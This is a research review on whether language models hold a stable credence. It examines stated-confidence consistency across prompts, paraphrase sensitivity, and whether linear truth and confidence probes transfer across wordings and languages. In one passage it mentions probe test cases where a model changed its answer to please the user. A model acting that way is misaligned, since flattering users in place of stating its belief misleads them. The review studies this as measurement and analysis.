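A model samples its words at random, so it can reason differently about the same case each time. To test whether its belief changes too, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a probability. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the answers to a given case.

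A follow-up used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and put all 16 prompts after each piece. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another piece about the same case, but answers that followed the same piece usually predicted each other better, sometimes much better. So z partly measures something common to all conversations with the model and partly something specific to a single conversation.

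The reasoning adds no facts about the patient, yet it changes the probability the model then states. This suggests that the model partly builds its estimate as it writes, which is a problem for the hypothesis of one stored credence. The result also offers an explanation of agreement that needs no hidden state. When several answers follow the same reasoning, the model can read that text each time, so the text may be their common cause. Shared reasoning cannot explain the agreement in the main experiment, because the model wrote new reasoning for every prompt, although the case description was still the same.

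### Three formats that hardly agree

Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. The models expressed confidence in their answers as an integer from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass under a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above two thirds.

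Before running the study, the team registered a prediction that each pair of formats would have a rank correlation of at least 0.60, where 1 means that both formats put the questions in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The results were far lower:

| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integer and label | 0.126 |
| Integer and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

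Coarse formats explain only part of this. A choice between two options can't rank questions finely enough to have a rank correlation of 1 with a continuous confidence score. If a perfectly consistent model declined to answer 27% of questions, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.77. The integers were coarse too, since most were 90 or higher. But coarseness can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one. The models also declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they gave an integer of 90 or more, although anyone who was really 90% confident would answer.

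Stated confidence also correlated only weakly with the probes' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.086 across the test questions. The correlation rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both scores separately for each model and question set, but they attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. The same confound can make unrelated mechanisms appear to share a factor. The probes' scores agreed moderately with the consistency of sampled answers in most cases, which is less surprising because the researchers had trained the probes to predict it.

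The classifier that saw only the words of the question, with more weight on rare ones, was a strong baseline. On questions about well-known subjects, it reached an AUROC of 0.838 for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, against 0.796 for the probe at the first layer where it met the researchers' standard. The probe reached 0.879 at its best layer, and in all eleven tests on factual recall the best-layer probe outperformed the word classifier, although choosing the best of 21 layers favours the probe. The word classifier was much less useful on school arithmetic problems, where it scored 0.495 for the 7-billion-parameter base model, against 0.708 for the probe at the first layer that met the standard. A probe for factual questions therefore has to outperform the word classifier before its success is much evidence about confidence.

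### Why the two studies disagree

The use of different statistics does not explain the gap between the studies' results. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.247 is equivalent to a concordance of about 0.58, far below 0.8. Smolin and Wilder combined many answers, but that does not explain the gap either, because one stated probability was nearly enough for their best models.

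Changing the format cannot be the whole explanation either, because Smolin and Wilder varied it at least as much, from numbers to bets, and capable models remained predictable. Their study gave different models the same tasks and prompts, so it is fairly direct evidence that capability matters. Other work also suggests this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under simple prompts, whether or not they are right. In *Look It Up* (2025), by contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 queries under two differently worded requests for a score between 0 and 1, and the scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.

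But the tasks also differ in how much information the prompt provides. The kidney prompts include the patient's risk factors, and any mechanism that responds to age and diabetes will rank the patients similarly. A question about an obscure fact provides much less. Smolin and Wilder also kept the proposition the same across all 16 prompts, whereas Ghosh and colleagues measured confidence in the model's own answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored, so two confidence scores may be about different claims.

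Capability and the ceiling on stated confidence are probably the main causes, but the effects of task and written reasoning remain unclear. Running the 16 prompts on the Qwen2.5 models and the three formats on GPT-5.6 Terra would help separate these factors.

### Averaging over paraphrases

Neither study reworded the questions. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Mapping from Meaning*, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They sampled 12 answers to each question, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases. They then turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured uncertainty by the variance of the vectors. If wording made no difference, sampling across paraphrases would not make this measure better at predicting mistakes.

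For GPT-3.5 on the TriviaQA dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.835 with one wording to 0.874 with four. For the chat version of Llama 2, it rose from 0.792 with one wording to 0.836 with six, but for the base version it rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. The chat version is the base version with additional training, and Cox and colleagues conclude that such training may make a model more sensitive to wording. These models are old and far weaker than current ones, so the comparison may not hold today.

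Cox and colleagues also calculated the share of variance that came from differences between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, this share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model on TriviaQA, compared with the 16.7% they would expect from random sampling alone. However, to avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a small constant to the top of the fraction and twice that constant to the bottom, so a question with 12 identical answers scores 50%. If the percentages are averages over questions, giving the same answer every time can make a model look sensitive to wording. The AUROC results do not have this problem.

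They call the average over paraphrases the model's true distribution of answers to the question's meaning. Their argument assumes that every wording counts equally and then defines the true distribution as the average. Better predictions from averaging don't show that the model contains such a distribution. Averaging several people's forecasts also often beats a single forecast, even though the forecasters share no belief.

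### How large the spread is

Some researchers require any confidence estimate to stay the same when the wording changes. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using 1,500 facts, each worded two ways. The model's stated confidence changed by only 0.025 on average, but most of the stated values were close to 1. Confidence based on agreement among 16 sampled answers changed by 0.163.

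Much of that 0.163 could come from sampling. If a model had a 50% chance of giving its most common answer under both wordings, the share of that answer in two sets of 16 would still differ by about 0.14 on average. Matta and colleagues reply that in six other models the spread grew from 0.438 to 0.508 when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, though sampling noise alone should have shrunk it. Those figures measure the spread across several paraphrases, which is wider than the gap between two.

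Larger models were no steadier on this measure. Within the Llama 3 family, the spread of sampling agreement rose from 0.252 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.625 for the 70-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that a very weak model gives scattered answers under every wording, so its agreement is always low and can't vary much. Asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced the spread only from 0.498 to 0.488, so written reasoning alone is less likely to explain the agreement in Smolin and Wilder's study.

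Even a useless score can be invariant, so Xia and colleagues also test for sensitivity, which requires confidence to change when the meaning of the answer changes. In a simulation, a score that reflected only the difficulty of the question had perfect stability, no sensitivity and an AUROC of 0.83. Stated confidence from real models also had low sensitivity, at 0.03 to 0.08 across four datasets, compared with 0.18 to 0.28 for the probability of "True".

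The size of the spread depends heavily on the measure and on what researchers keep constant:

| Study | What changed | Spread in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Instruction to answer | Average standard deviation of 0.01–0.02 for stated confidence, 0.05–0.07 for the probability of "True", and 0.08–0.14 for a probe on the last token of the answer |
| Meyer and colleagues | Request for confidence in a fixed answer | Average change of 0.043–0.084 |
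| Matta and colleagues | Wording of the question | Average change of 0.025 for stated confidence and 0.163 for sampling agreement |

Small average changes in confidence scores can still matter. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their request to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed 0.8, a cut-off someone might use to decide which answers to check. One rewording asked how likely the answer was to be wrong, and they subtracted the reply from 1. If a model's credence is coherent, the result should match the original score, but the two differed by 0.043 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.066 for Claude Sonnet 5.

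Xia and colleagues also left out the prompts that had the largest effect, those that changed the answer. They compared confidence only when a new instruction produced an answer with the same meaning as the original, which happened for 88% of instructions on TriviaQA but only 64% on PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question to models in 30 paraphrases and found that rewording alone corrected some mistakes. Among the questions that a Gemma model first got wrong but answered correctly under some other condition, the median share of paraphrases with a correct answer was 17%. If each paraphrase independently had that chance, two paraphrases would produce at least one correct answer only 31% of the time, and ten would do so 84% of the time, so a study with only two wordings can easily miss this instability.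 Kim and colleagues found that their classification of mistakes stabilized at about ten paraphrases.

Ordinary paraphrases may also be an easy test. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), estimates stayed within a preset margin for 93.8% and 100% of paraphrases in two sets of results. These figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3% when the prompt gave the same information but put the evidence first. The estimates moved in the expected direction when the evidence itself changed, so their stability under paraphrase was not simply a failure to respond to the prompt's content.

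### A real state or a useful fiction

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The strongest models might meet an instrumentalist's standard for belief, at least in the three domains, but a realist needs to know whether z corresponds to anything the model computes.

The kidney cases show how z could predict the model's answers well even if nothing inside the model represents it. Suppose that one mechanism produces the stated probability and adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each decade of age and 1 for diabetes. A separate mechanism makes the screening decision and adds 1 for each decade and 2 for diabetes. The second set of weights is exactly twice the first, so one number per patient predicts both answers, including for new patients. More prompts about age and diabetes would not reveal that the mechanisms are separate,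 but changing one of them inside the model would.

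## Whether a probe trained on one wording works on another

Separate mechanisms can produce matching answers, as in the kidney example, so the next step is to test whether a probe trained on activations from one wording also works on activations from another. If it does, the activations under both wordings carry some of the same information in the same form. Published results range from nearly complete transfer to almost none, partly because the studies trained their probes to predict different things and changed different parts of the prompt.

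### Running the test

Suppose researchers have true and false statements about 1,000 films, each in two wordings. Wording A is "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and wording B is "The director of *Fight Club* was David Fincher".

Researchers first choose a label for the probe to predict. One option is whether the statement is true, which bears on the model's credence as long as its beliefs about the subject are mostly right. Another is whether the model answered a question correctly, in which case the result is about the model's confidence in its answers. They could also use the probability the model assigns to "true" under wording A. That label would include the model's false beliefs, but it would also reflect any quirks of that wording.

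Next, the researchers set aside 300 films and fit the probe to wording A of the other 700. They then freeze the probe, keeping its weights, its constant and any rescaling of the activations unchanged, and use it to score wording B of the 300 films. A low AUROC could mean either that the probe doesn't transfer or that the activations under wording B contain little information that any probe could use. To tell which, the researchers fit a new probe to wording B of the same 700 films and test it on wording B of the same 300.

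A ratio then shows how much of the available information the original probe recovered:

transfer ratio = (AUROC across − 0.5) / (AUROC within − 0.5)

The "across" score comes from a probe trained on wording A and tested on wording B, and the "within" score comes from a probe trained and tested on B. Subtracting 0.5 from each score removes what guessing would achieve, and the ratio is the across result divided by the within result. If the across score is 0.80 and the within score is 0.90, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the probe trained on A does as well on B as the probe trained on B, 0 means it does no better than guessing, and a negative ratio means it ranks the statements backwards. The ratio is unreliable when the within score is close to 0.5, because one small, noisy number is then divided by another.

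Simple probes suit this test. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 ways of summarising a model's internal signals across seven datasets. Linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat on the dataset they were trained on, and they reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled examples. More flexible probes generally did worse on new datasets, probably because they had learned patterns specific to the training dataset.

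### Ranking and scale

AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so a probe can have a transfer ratio of 1 and still give different readings under the two wordings. Suppose the probe's sums for three films are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 under wording A, which the logistic function converts to 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. If every sum is 2 lower under wording B, the readings become 0.50, 0.18 and 0.05. The order is the same, but the reading for the second film has fallen from above 0.5 to well below it, so the model's confidence in that claim seems much lower.

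If the model stores one credence, both the ranking and the scale should transfer. A uniform shift is weak evidence against this hypothesis, because every wording leaves some trace in the activations, and part of that trace may lie along the probe's direction without reflecting belief. Differences that vary from film to film are harder to explain this way. Researchers can separate the two by plotting each film's sum under B against its sum under A. A uniform shift moves the whole line up or down, while film-specific differences scatter the points around it.

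Some studies remove the shift before testing. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*) subtracted the average activation for each format and topic because they wanted to know whether the direction transferred and expected the offset to depend on the prompt. This is reasonable, but success after the subtraction does not show whether the probe's scale also transfers.

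Good average performance can also hide large changes for individual facts. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (*Factual Confidence of LLMs*, 2024) trained probes on eight open models to recognise true statements, then tested them on about eight paraphrases of each statement. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, is higher when a probe's scores separate true statements from false ones better. The area hardly changed across paraphrases. Its largest standard deviation across ten sets of paraphrases was 3 percentage points, for a related probe that predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly.

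Yet the readings for one fact sometimes had a standard deviation of 0.5 across its paraphrases, which for scores between 0 and 1 means that about half were near 0 and half near 1. Many other facts had almost the same reading under every paraphrase. A probe's overall performance can stay the same despite this variation if, for example, it misreads 100 facts in 1,000 under each wording, but a different 100 each time. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the models often encode facts in a way that depends on phrasing. The variation could also come from the probe, which may respond to features of a sentence that don't affect the model's answer.

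### Controls

All wordings of a question have to go together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising the question. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), a study of fine-tuned models, splitting the data by question lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at worst, so leakage made little difference there.

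Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe scores when the labels carry no information. Zolfaghari's probes scored between 0.495 and 0.500 after shuffling, as expected. The baseline was higher in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), where probes fitted to control labels averaged 0.64 to 0.69 accuracy in three small Qwen models, so a probe fitted to the real labels had to exceed that. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the labels and replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Their probes for true statements about animals reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the randomized version.

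A text-only baseline is just as important, because a classifier using only the words of a question matched early-layer probes in nine of Ghosh and colleagues' eleven recall tests. For a transfer test, researchers should train that classifier on wording A and score it on wording B. Paraphrases usually contain the same names and dates, so a classifier that has learned to associate "Fincher" with true statements may transfer without using the model's activations.

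Whether a probe works on another wording also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Testing only layer 8 would therefore have suggested that the model had no common representation of truth.

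*Causal Tongue-Tie* gives a similar warning about a different property, the direction of cause and effect in a short text. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on two parts of another had accuracies of 0.51 and 0.61 at layer 16 but 0.84 and 0.91 at layer 24. The researchers picked layer 24 because transfer was best there, which biases the reported accuracies upward. Choosing the layer on separate data would avoid this.

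Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the token position it is applied to. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed the falsehood. Adding a fixed closing request to consider whether the conversation contained lies restored much of the performance, and even a request to count letters helped somewhat. The model still held the information after the small talk, but the last token no longer carried it in a form the probe could use.

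### Why a low cosine does not prove two representations

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A cosine near 0 between the probes for wordings A and B does not by itself show that the model represents the claim in two different ways.

Two probes can have very different weights and still give nearly the same scores. Suppose two of the numbers in the activation vector are nearly equal, and their values for three statements are (2.0, 2.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (−1.0, −1.1). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and a probe with weights (0, 1) gives 2.1, 0.4 and −1.1. The weight vectors are at right angles, but either probe could replace the other. Small chance differences in the training data may determine which of the two numbers a trained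 probe relies on.

Two probes can also have weights with a high cosine but give opposing scores. The weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. But if the first input has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and the second varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all the variation in the scores comes from the second input, and the two probes' scores have a correlation of −0.98.

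Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a cosine that takes this variation into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives how much each number varies and how much each pair varies together. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the scores. For the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) above, it is close to 1.

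Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. Their weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In one simulation, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 1%. The weighted version requires a probe fitted to the test data, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one. Still, the comparison shows that an ordinary cosine may be a poor measure of how well a probe transfers.

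In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on another dataset, HaluEval. The directions for the two datasets had a cosine of only 0.08, which they describe as essentially orthogonal. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the TruthfulQA probe scored 0.237 on HaluEval, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.984. This gives a transfer ratio of −0.54. Although the directions were nearly orthogonal, the TruthfulQA probe's scores were still closely related to correctness on HaluEval, but with the sign reversed.

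If a probe trained on one wording fails on another, the two wordings may still share a direction, because the probe will use anything that predicts the label in its training data, including features that exist only under that wording. Training one probe on several wordings at once discourages this, since a feature specific to one wording doesn't help with the others. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements scored only about 0.55 on cases where a model changed its answer to please the user, while a single probe trained on every kind of data did well on each kind.

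Joint training gives more convincing evidence of a shared representation when the test data are left out of it. Cho and colleagues held out whole datasets. When they trained on several datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone, average AUROC on the unseen dataset rose from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral-7B and from 0.660 to 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.500 to 0.503 for the smallest GPT-2 model. The same design would work for paraphrases, with the probe trained on wordings A, C and D and tested on B.

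### Rewording the answer

Cho and colleagues also tested whether their probe still worked when the answer was phrased differently. They took a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and made five versions of each answer. One was the original, and each of the others added a different opening ("The answer is", "To be precise", "In other words" or "Simply put"). They recorded Qwen2-7B's activations at the last token.

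The variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of the same answer (an F-ratio of 17.4), so correctness mattered far more than phrasing. But the ratio was calculated in a small set of directions chosen because they varied with correctness, which makes a high ratio more likely.

The probe scored 0.998 on the original answers from its training questions and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. Cho and colleagues describe this as a loss of 7.2%. Part of that loss comes from the new questions, because a probe nearly always does worse on questions it was not trained on. They also report 0.94 for the same model on new questions with the original answers. Compared with that score, rewording lowered performance by about 0.014. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives a transfer ratio of 0.426 / 0.44 = 0.97. The ratio is approximate because they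 did not fit a separate probe to the reworded answers.

The test was also easy. All four openings come before the answer, so the last token, where the probe reads the activations, is the same in every version. A sentence with a different structure, such as "It was Fincher who directed it", would better test whether the probe responds to the meaning.

### Rewording the question

Zolfaghari's results look like the opposite of Cho and colleagues'. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, then trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. On the original wording, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every model. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 held-out questions reworded by replacing words, changing the sentence structure or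 translating into another language and back. The transfer ratio relative to the original wording was between 0.05 and 0.19.

This result is weak evidence about credence, because fine-tuning created much of the difference the probe detects. Before fine-tuning, the same procedure gave AUROCs of only 0.725 to 0.838. Fine-tuning also leaves a mark unrelated to honesty, since probes could distinguish two equally honest copies trained on random data with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari points out that this mark and the honesty direction have a low cosine, mostly below 0.05, but for the reasons above, that is limited reassurance.

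However, the same probes kept an AUROC above 0.99 in four of the five models when Zolfaghari tested them on MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions. Those questions differ from every TruthfulQA question in both wording and subject. A direction that depended on the phrasing of the TruthfulQA questions should have failed on MMLU too, so some other difference between the two tests may have contributed to the collapse.

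*Causal Tongue-Tie* avoids the problem of fine-tuning by using an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It tested five versions of each question about cause and effect, including a passive one, an indirect one and one in Chinese. A probe trained on any single version had an accuracy of at least 0.95 on that version. Accuracy on the other versions averaged 0.672, and for some pairs of versions it was at chance. The paper concludes that the model has no single direction that works across all five versions at the layer it probed.

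The poor transfer doesn't quite establish that the versions lack a common direction. The test used the same 80 items for fitting and scoring, which should have helped the probes and makes their poor transfer more striking. But accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off. If a new version raised every score by the same amount, a probe could label every item "yes" and be right half the time, even though it still ranked the items perfectly. The researchers also ran the test only at layer 16, where transfer between datasets was poor too, and did not repeat it at layer 24. Training on four versions and testing on the fifth would test more directly for a common direction.

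Other studies suggest that such fragility is common. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes performed worse after superficial changes to a statement's presentation. This held across several probing methods, model families and datasets, even for models that usually answered correctly. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that shortening the prompt to a minimal version lowered one probe's AUROC by 8.1 points, about twice the average loss from transferring such probes to a different model. Probes transferred from another model lost much less when the prompt changed, perhaps because only the more robust features had transferred.

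### Changing the instruction

Poulis and colleagues compared probes for truth under different instructions. The first prompt contained only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The second asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the probes trained on the two prompts were almost orthogonal. When the researchers applied the first probe to activations from the second prompt, its AUROC fell sharply at some layers but fell little at others. For statements that required the model to count how many cities on a list were in a country, the AUROC fell sharply at all layers.

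Probes trained on prompts that asked for a judgement in different words were closely aligned. One prompt asked whether the statement was true or false, and another asked whether the model could evaluate the statement's truthfulness. Whether a prompt asked for an answer at all affected the probes much more than the wording of the request.

Further tests traced the effect to the end of the prompt. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop changed almost nothing. Removing "Answer" made the probe resemble the one from the bare statement again, even though the question "Is the following correct?" was still there. Putting a nonsense sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the probe's direction, but by less than a real request to judge the statement did.

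A likely explanation is that the model uses the last token for a different task in each case. After a bare statement, it predicts what text might follow, and after "Answer:" it prepares a reply. This fits Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's finding about closing requests. It also means that researchers studying paraphrases should keep the end of the prompt fixed, or they may mistake a change of task for a change in how the model represents the claim.

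### Changing the language

Translation is a demanding form of paraphrase because it keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word. If a probe trained in one language works in another, it is less likely to be relying on the text alone, especially when the languages use different scripts.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's answers to questions in French and tested it on five other languages. The label was whether the model's own answer was correct, so the probe measures answer confidence. For comparison, they trained another probe on each test language. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and activations from the last token of the answer, the AUROCs on a set of open-ended questions called MKQA give these ratios:

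| Test language | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on test language | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse as languages become less similar to French. This roughly holds across all their results, although Russian, despite its different script, did better here than Polish or English. On their other dataset, a translated version of MMLU, the ratios ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, with Japanese at 0.76. The low ratio for Japanese on MKQA may partly reflect how few answers the model got right in that language (only 12%). The AI judge that marked the answers also agreed less with human markers in Japanese.

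The probes' scale transferred less reliably than their ranking. To measure the error in scale, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by the probe's reading and averaged the gap between the reading and the share of correct answers in each group. On the Russian MMLU questions, the French probe still ranked answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.80 for the Russian probe, but its readings were off by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.14 for the Russian probe.

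Kyriakou and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to differences in how often the model is right in each language. They found that, across all pairs of languages, scale transferred better when accuracy was similar. That explanation looks incomplete here. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly in French and 22% in Russian, and a five-point gap is too small to produce an error of 0.42. English, at 40% correct, had a much larger gap but a smaller error of 0.24. Russian text probably also shifts the activations along the probe's direction.

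The probe relied most on the middle layers, and removing them reduced its performance most. Other research has also found representations shared between languages in those layers. Mahaut and colleagues had earlier found that probes transferred between languages. When they applied probes trained on English statements to translations, the areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish, where guessing would give 0.5. In the larger models, readings for the same facts in different languages had rank correlations above 0.7, but the distributions of readings still differed significantly between languages, so the readings were not interchangeable.

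### Why the results conflict

The main results differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Training label | What changed | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Whether a supplied answer is correct | Opening of the answer | About 0.97 |
| Kyriakou and colleagues (MKQA) | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Language | 0.38–1.03 |
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | Direction of cause and effect | Form of the question | 0.34–0.38, using accuracy |
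| Zolfaghari | Which fine-tuned copy produced the activations | Wording of the question | 0.05–0.19 |

The label is probably the most important difference between the results at the two ends of the table. A model is trained on enormous amounts of text in which the same fact appears in many forms, which puts some pressure on it to represent truth in a way that survives rewording. Zolfaghari's copies were fine-tuned on at most 800 examples each, which put much less pressure on them to represent the new distinction in a general way.

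Srey and colleagues found that probes did worse when researchers marked training answers by their overlap with a reference answer than when an AI judge marked them by meaning. In a multiple-choice test with Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues' method scored 0.957 on answers the researchers had supplied but 0.688 on answers the model had generated. This drop was far larger than the one from adding stock openings. Results for supplied answers may therefore not carry over to the answers a model gives in use.

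How well probes transfer also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. They take this as evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. They also tested only one layer per model, and Poulis and colleagues' results show that a failure on negation can disappear a few layers later. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from how early each one forms a general representation.

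The remaining difference is what changed in the prompt and where. Adding an opening before the answer doesn't change the last token, whereas adding text after the claim changes that token's role. Prompts that ask for reasoning have separate effects. Srey and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation often made probes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the model's accuracy did not fall.

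None of these studies varied the answer, question, instruction and language in one unmodified model while keeping the label the same, so the results can't show how much of the conflict comes from each source. The evidence is especially limited for paraphrased questions, the case closest to the three Fincher questions. Mahaut and colleagues found good transfer on average but unstable readings for many facts, and the two studies that found poor transfer tested properties other than confidence.

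### What transfer supports

When a probe transfers between wordings and passes the controls, the activations at that layer and token contain information about the label in a form common to those wordings. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the model responds only to phrasing, and against the hypothesis that it has several separate representations along unrelated directions. Separate representations that share a direction would still pass the test.

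Successful transfer to a new wording doesn't show what information a probe measures. A question stays just as obscure when it is reworded or even translated, so a probe that measured obscurity could transfer as well as one that measured confidence. When the label is truth, negation is a useful check. The middle-layer probes passed this check for simple facts about cities, working on both plain and negated statements.

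If a probe's ranking of facts by confidence carries over to a new wording but its readings for individual facts do not, the results fit a model that makes a new estimate for each prompt better than one that stores a single credence for each fact. Mahaut and colleagues found this pattern, although an unreliable probe could also produce it.

The model may also not use the information a probe finds. Researchers have found positions where a probe can read confidence but changing the activations does not affect the answer. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B, directions specific to one kind of statement raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but the direction that worked for every kind made performance slightly worse. The direction that transfers best may therefore not be the one the model uses to produce its answers.

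## Whether internal and reported confidence agree

A probe can work on every wording of a question and still measure something other than the confidence the model reports, so researchers compare the probe's readings with the model's reports. Most of these comparisons test which of the two better predicts the model's mistakes, but that does not show whether they have a common source.

### Three senses of agreement

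A probe's confidence estimates can match a model's reported confidence in how they rank questions, in their numerical values, or in how they change when someone rewords a question.

A probe and a model's stated confidence can have equal AUROCs but rank questions differently. Suppose a model answers questions A and B correctly and questions C and D incorrectly. From most to least confident, the probe orders them A, C, B, D, and the model's stated confidence orders them B, D, A, C. Each ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.6. Researchers therefore have to measure that correlation directly, as Ghosh and colleagues did, finding a correlation of 0.086. Even a high correlation could come from question difficulty, since two unrelated mechanisms may both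 respond to how obscure a film is.

Comparing the numbers is no better as a test. In the one-factor model, each measure has its own constant and loading, so two measures of one credence can give different numbers. Unrelated measures can also give the same numbers. For example, if two weather forecasters are both well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days that the first gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same is true of the second, even if they work separately.

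Checking whether internal and reported confidence shift together between wordings tests for a shared source more directly, because it compares each question with itself. Suppose a new wording lowers the model's stated confidence about *Fight Club* from 0.92 to 0.61 but raises it from 0.40 to 0.55 for an obscure film. If the probe's reading also falls for *Fight Club* and rises for the obscure film, and this pattern holds across hundreds of films, difficulty cannot explain it, because the new wording doesn't change how obscure the films are or whether the claims are true. To test this, researchers can subtract each question's log-odds under wording A from its log-odds under wording B, once for the probe and once for the stated confidence. They then subtract each measure's average change, which may be a general effect of the wording, and correlate the remaining changes across questions.

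A positive result, in which the probe's reading and the stated confidence shift together across paraphrases, could still come from two separate mechanisms that respond to the same words. It would also favour the view that the model makes a fresh estimate for each wording over the view that it stores a single credence. With a stored credence, a good probe's reading would stay steady while the stated confidence shifted. Two unrelated states could also produce that pattern, so it would not settle whether there is a shared representation.

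### How the training label decides what a probe measures

If researchers train a probe to predict whether answers are correct, it will use anything in the activations that helps, including information that has no effect on the model's confidence. Suppose a model is often wrong about films made before 1940 but states a confidence of 0.9 for every film. Its activations represent the date of each film, so the probe learns to give old films a low reading and becomes better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But the low reading comes from a link between date and accuracy that the probe learned in training, and the model may contain no state of low confidence.

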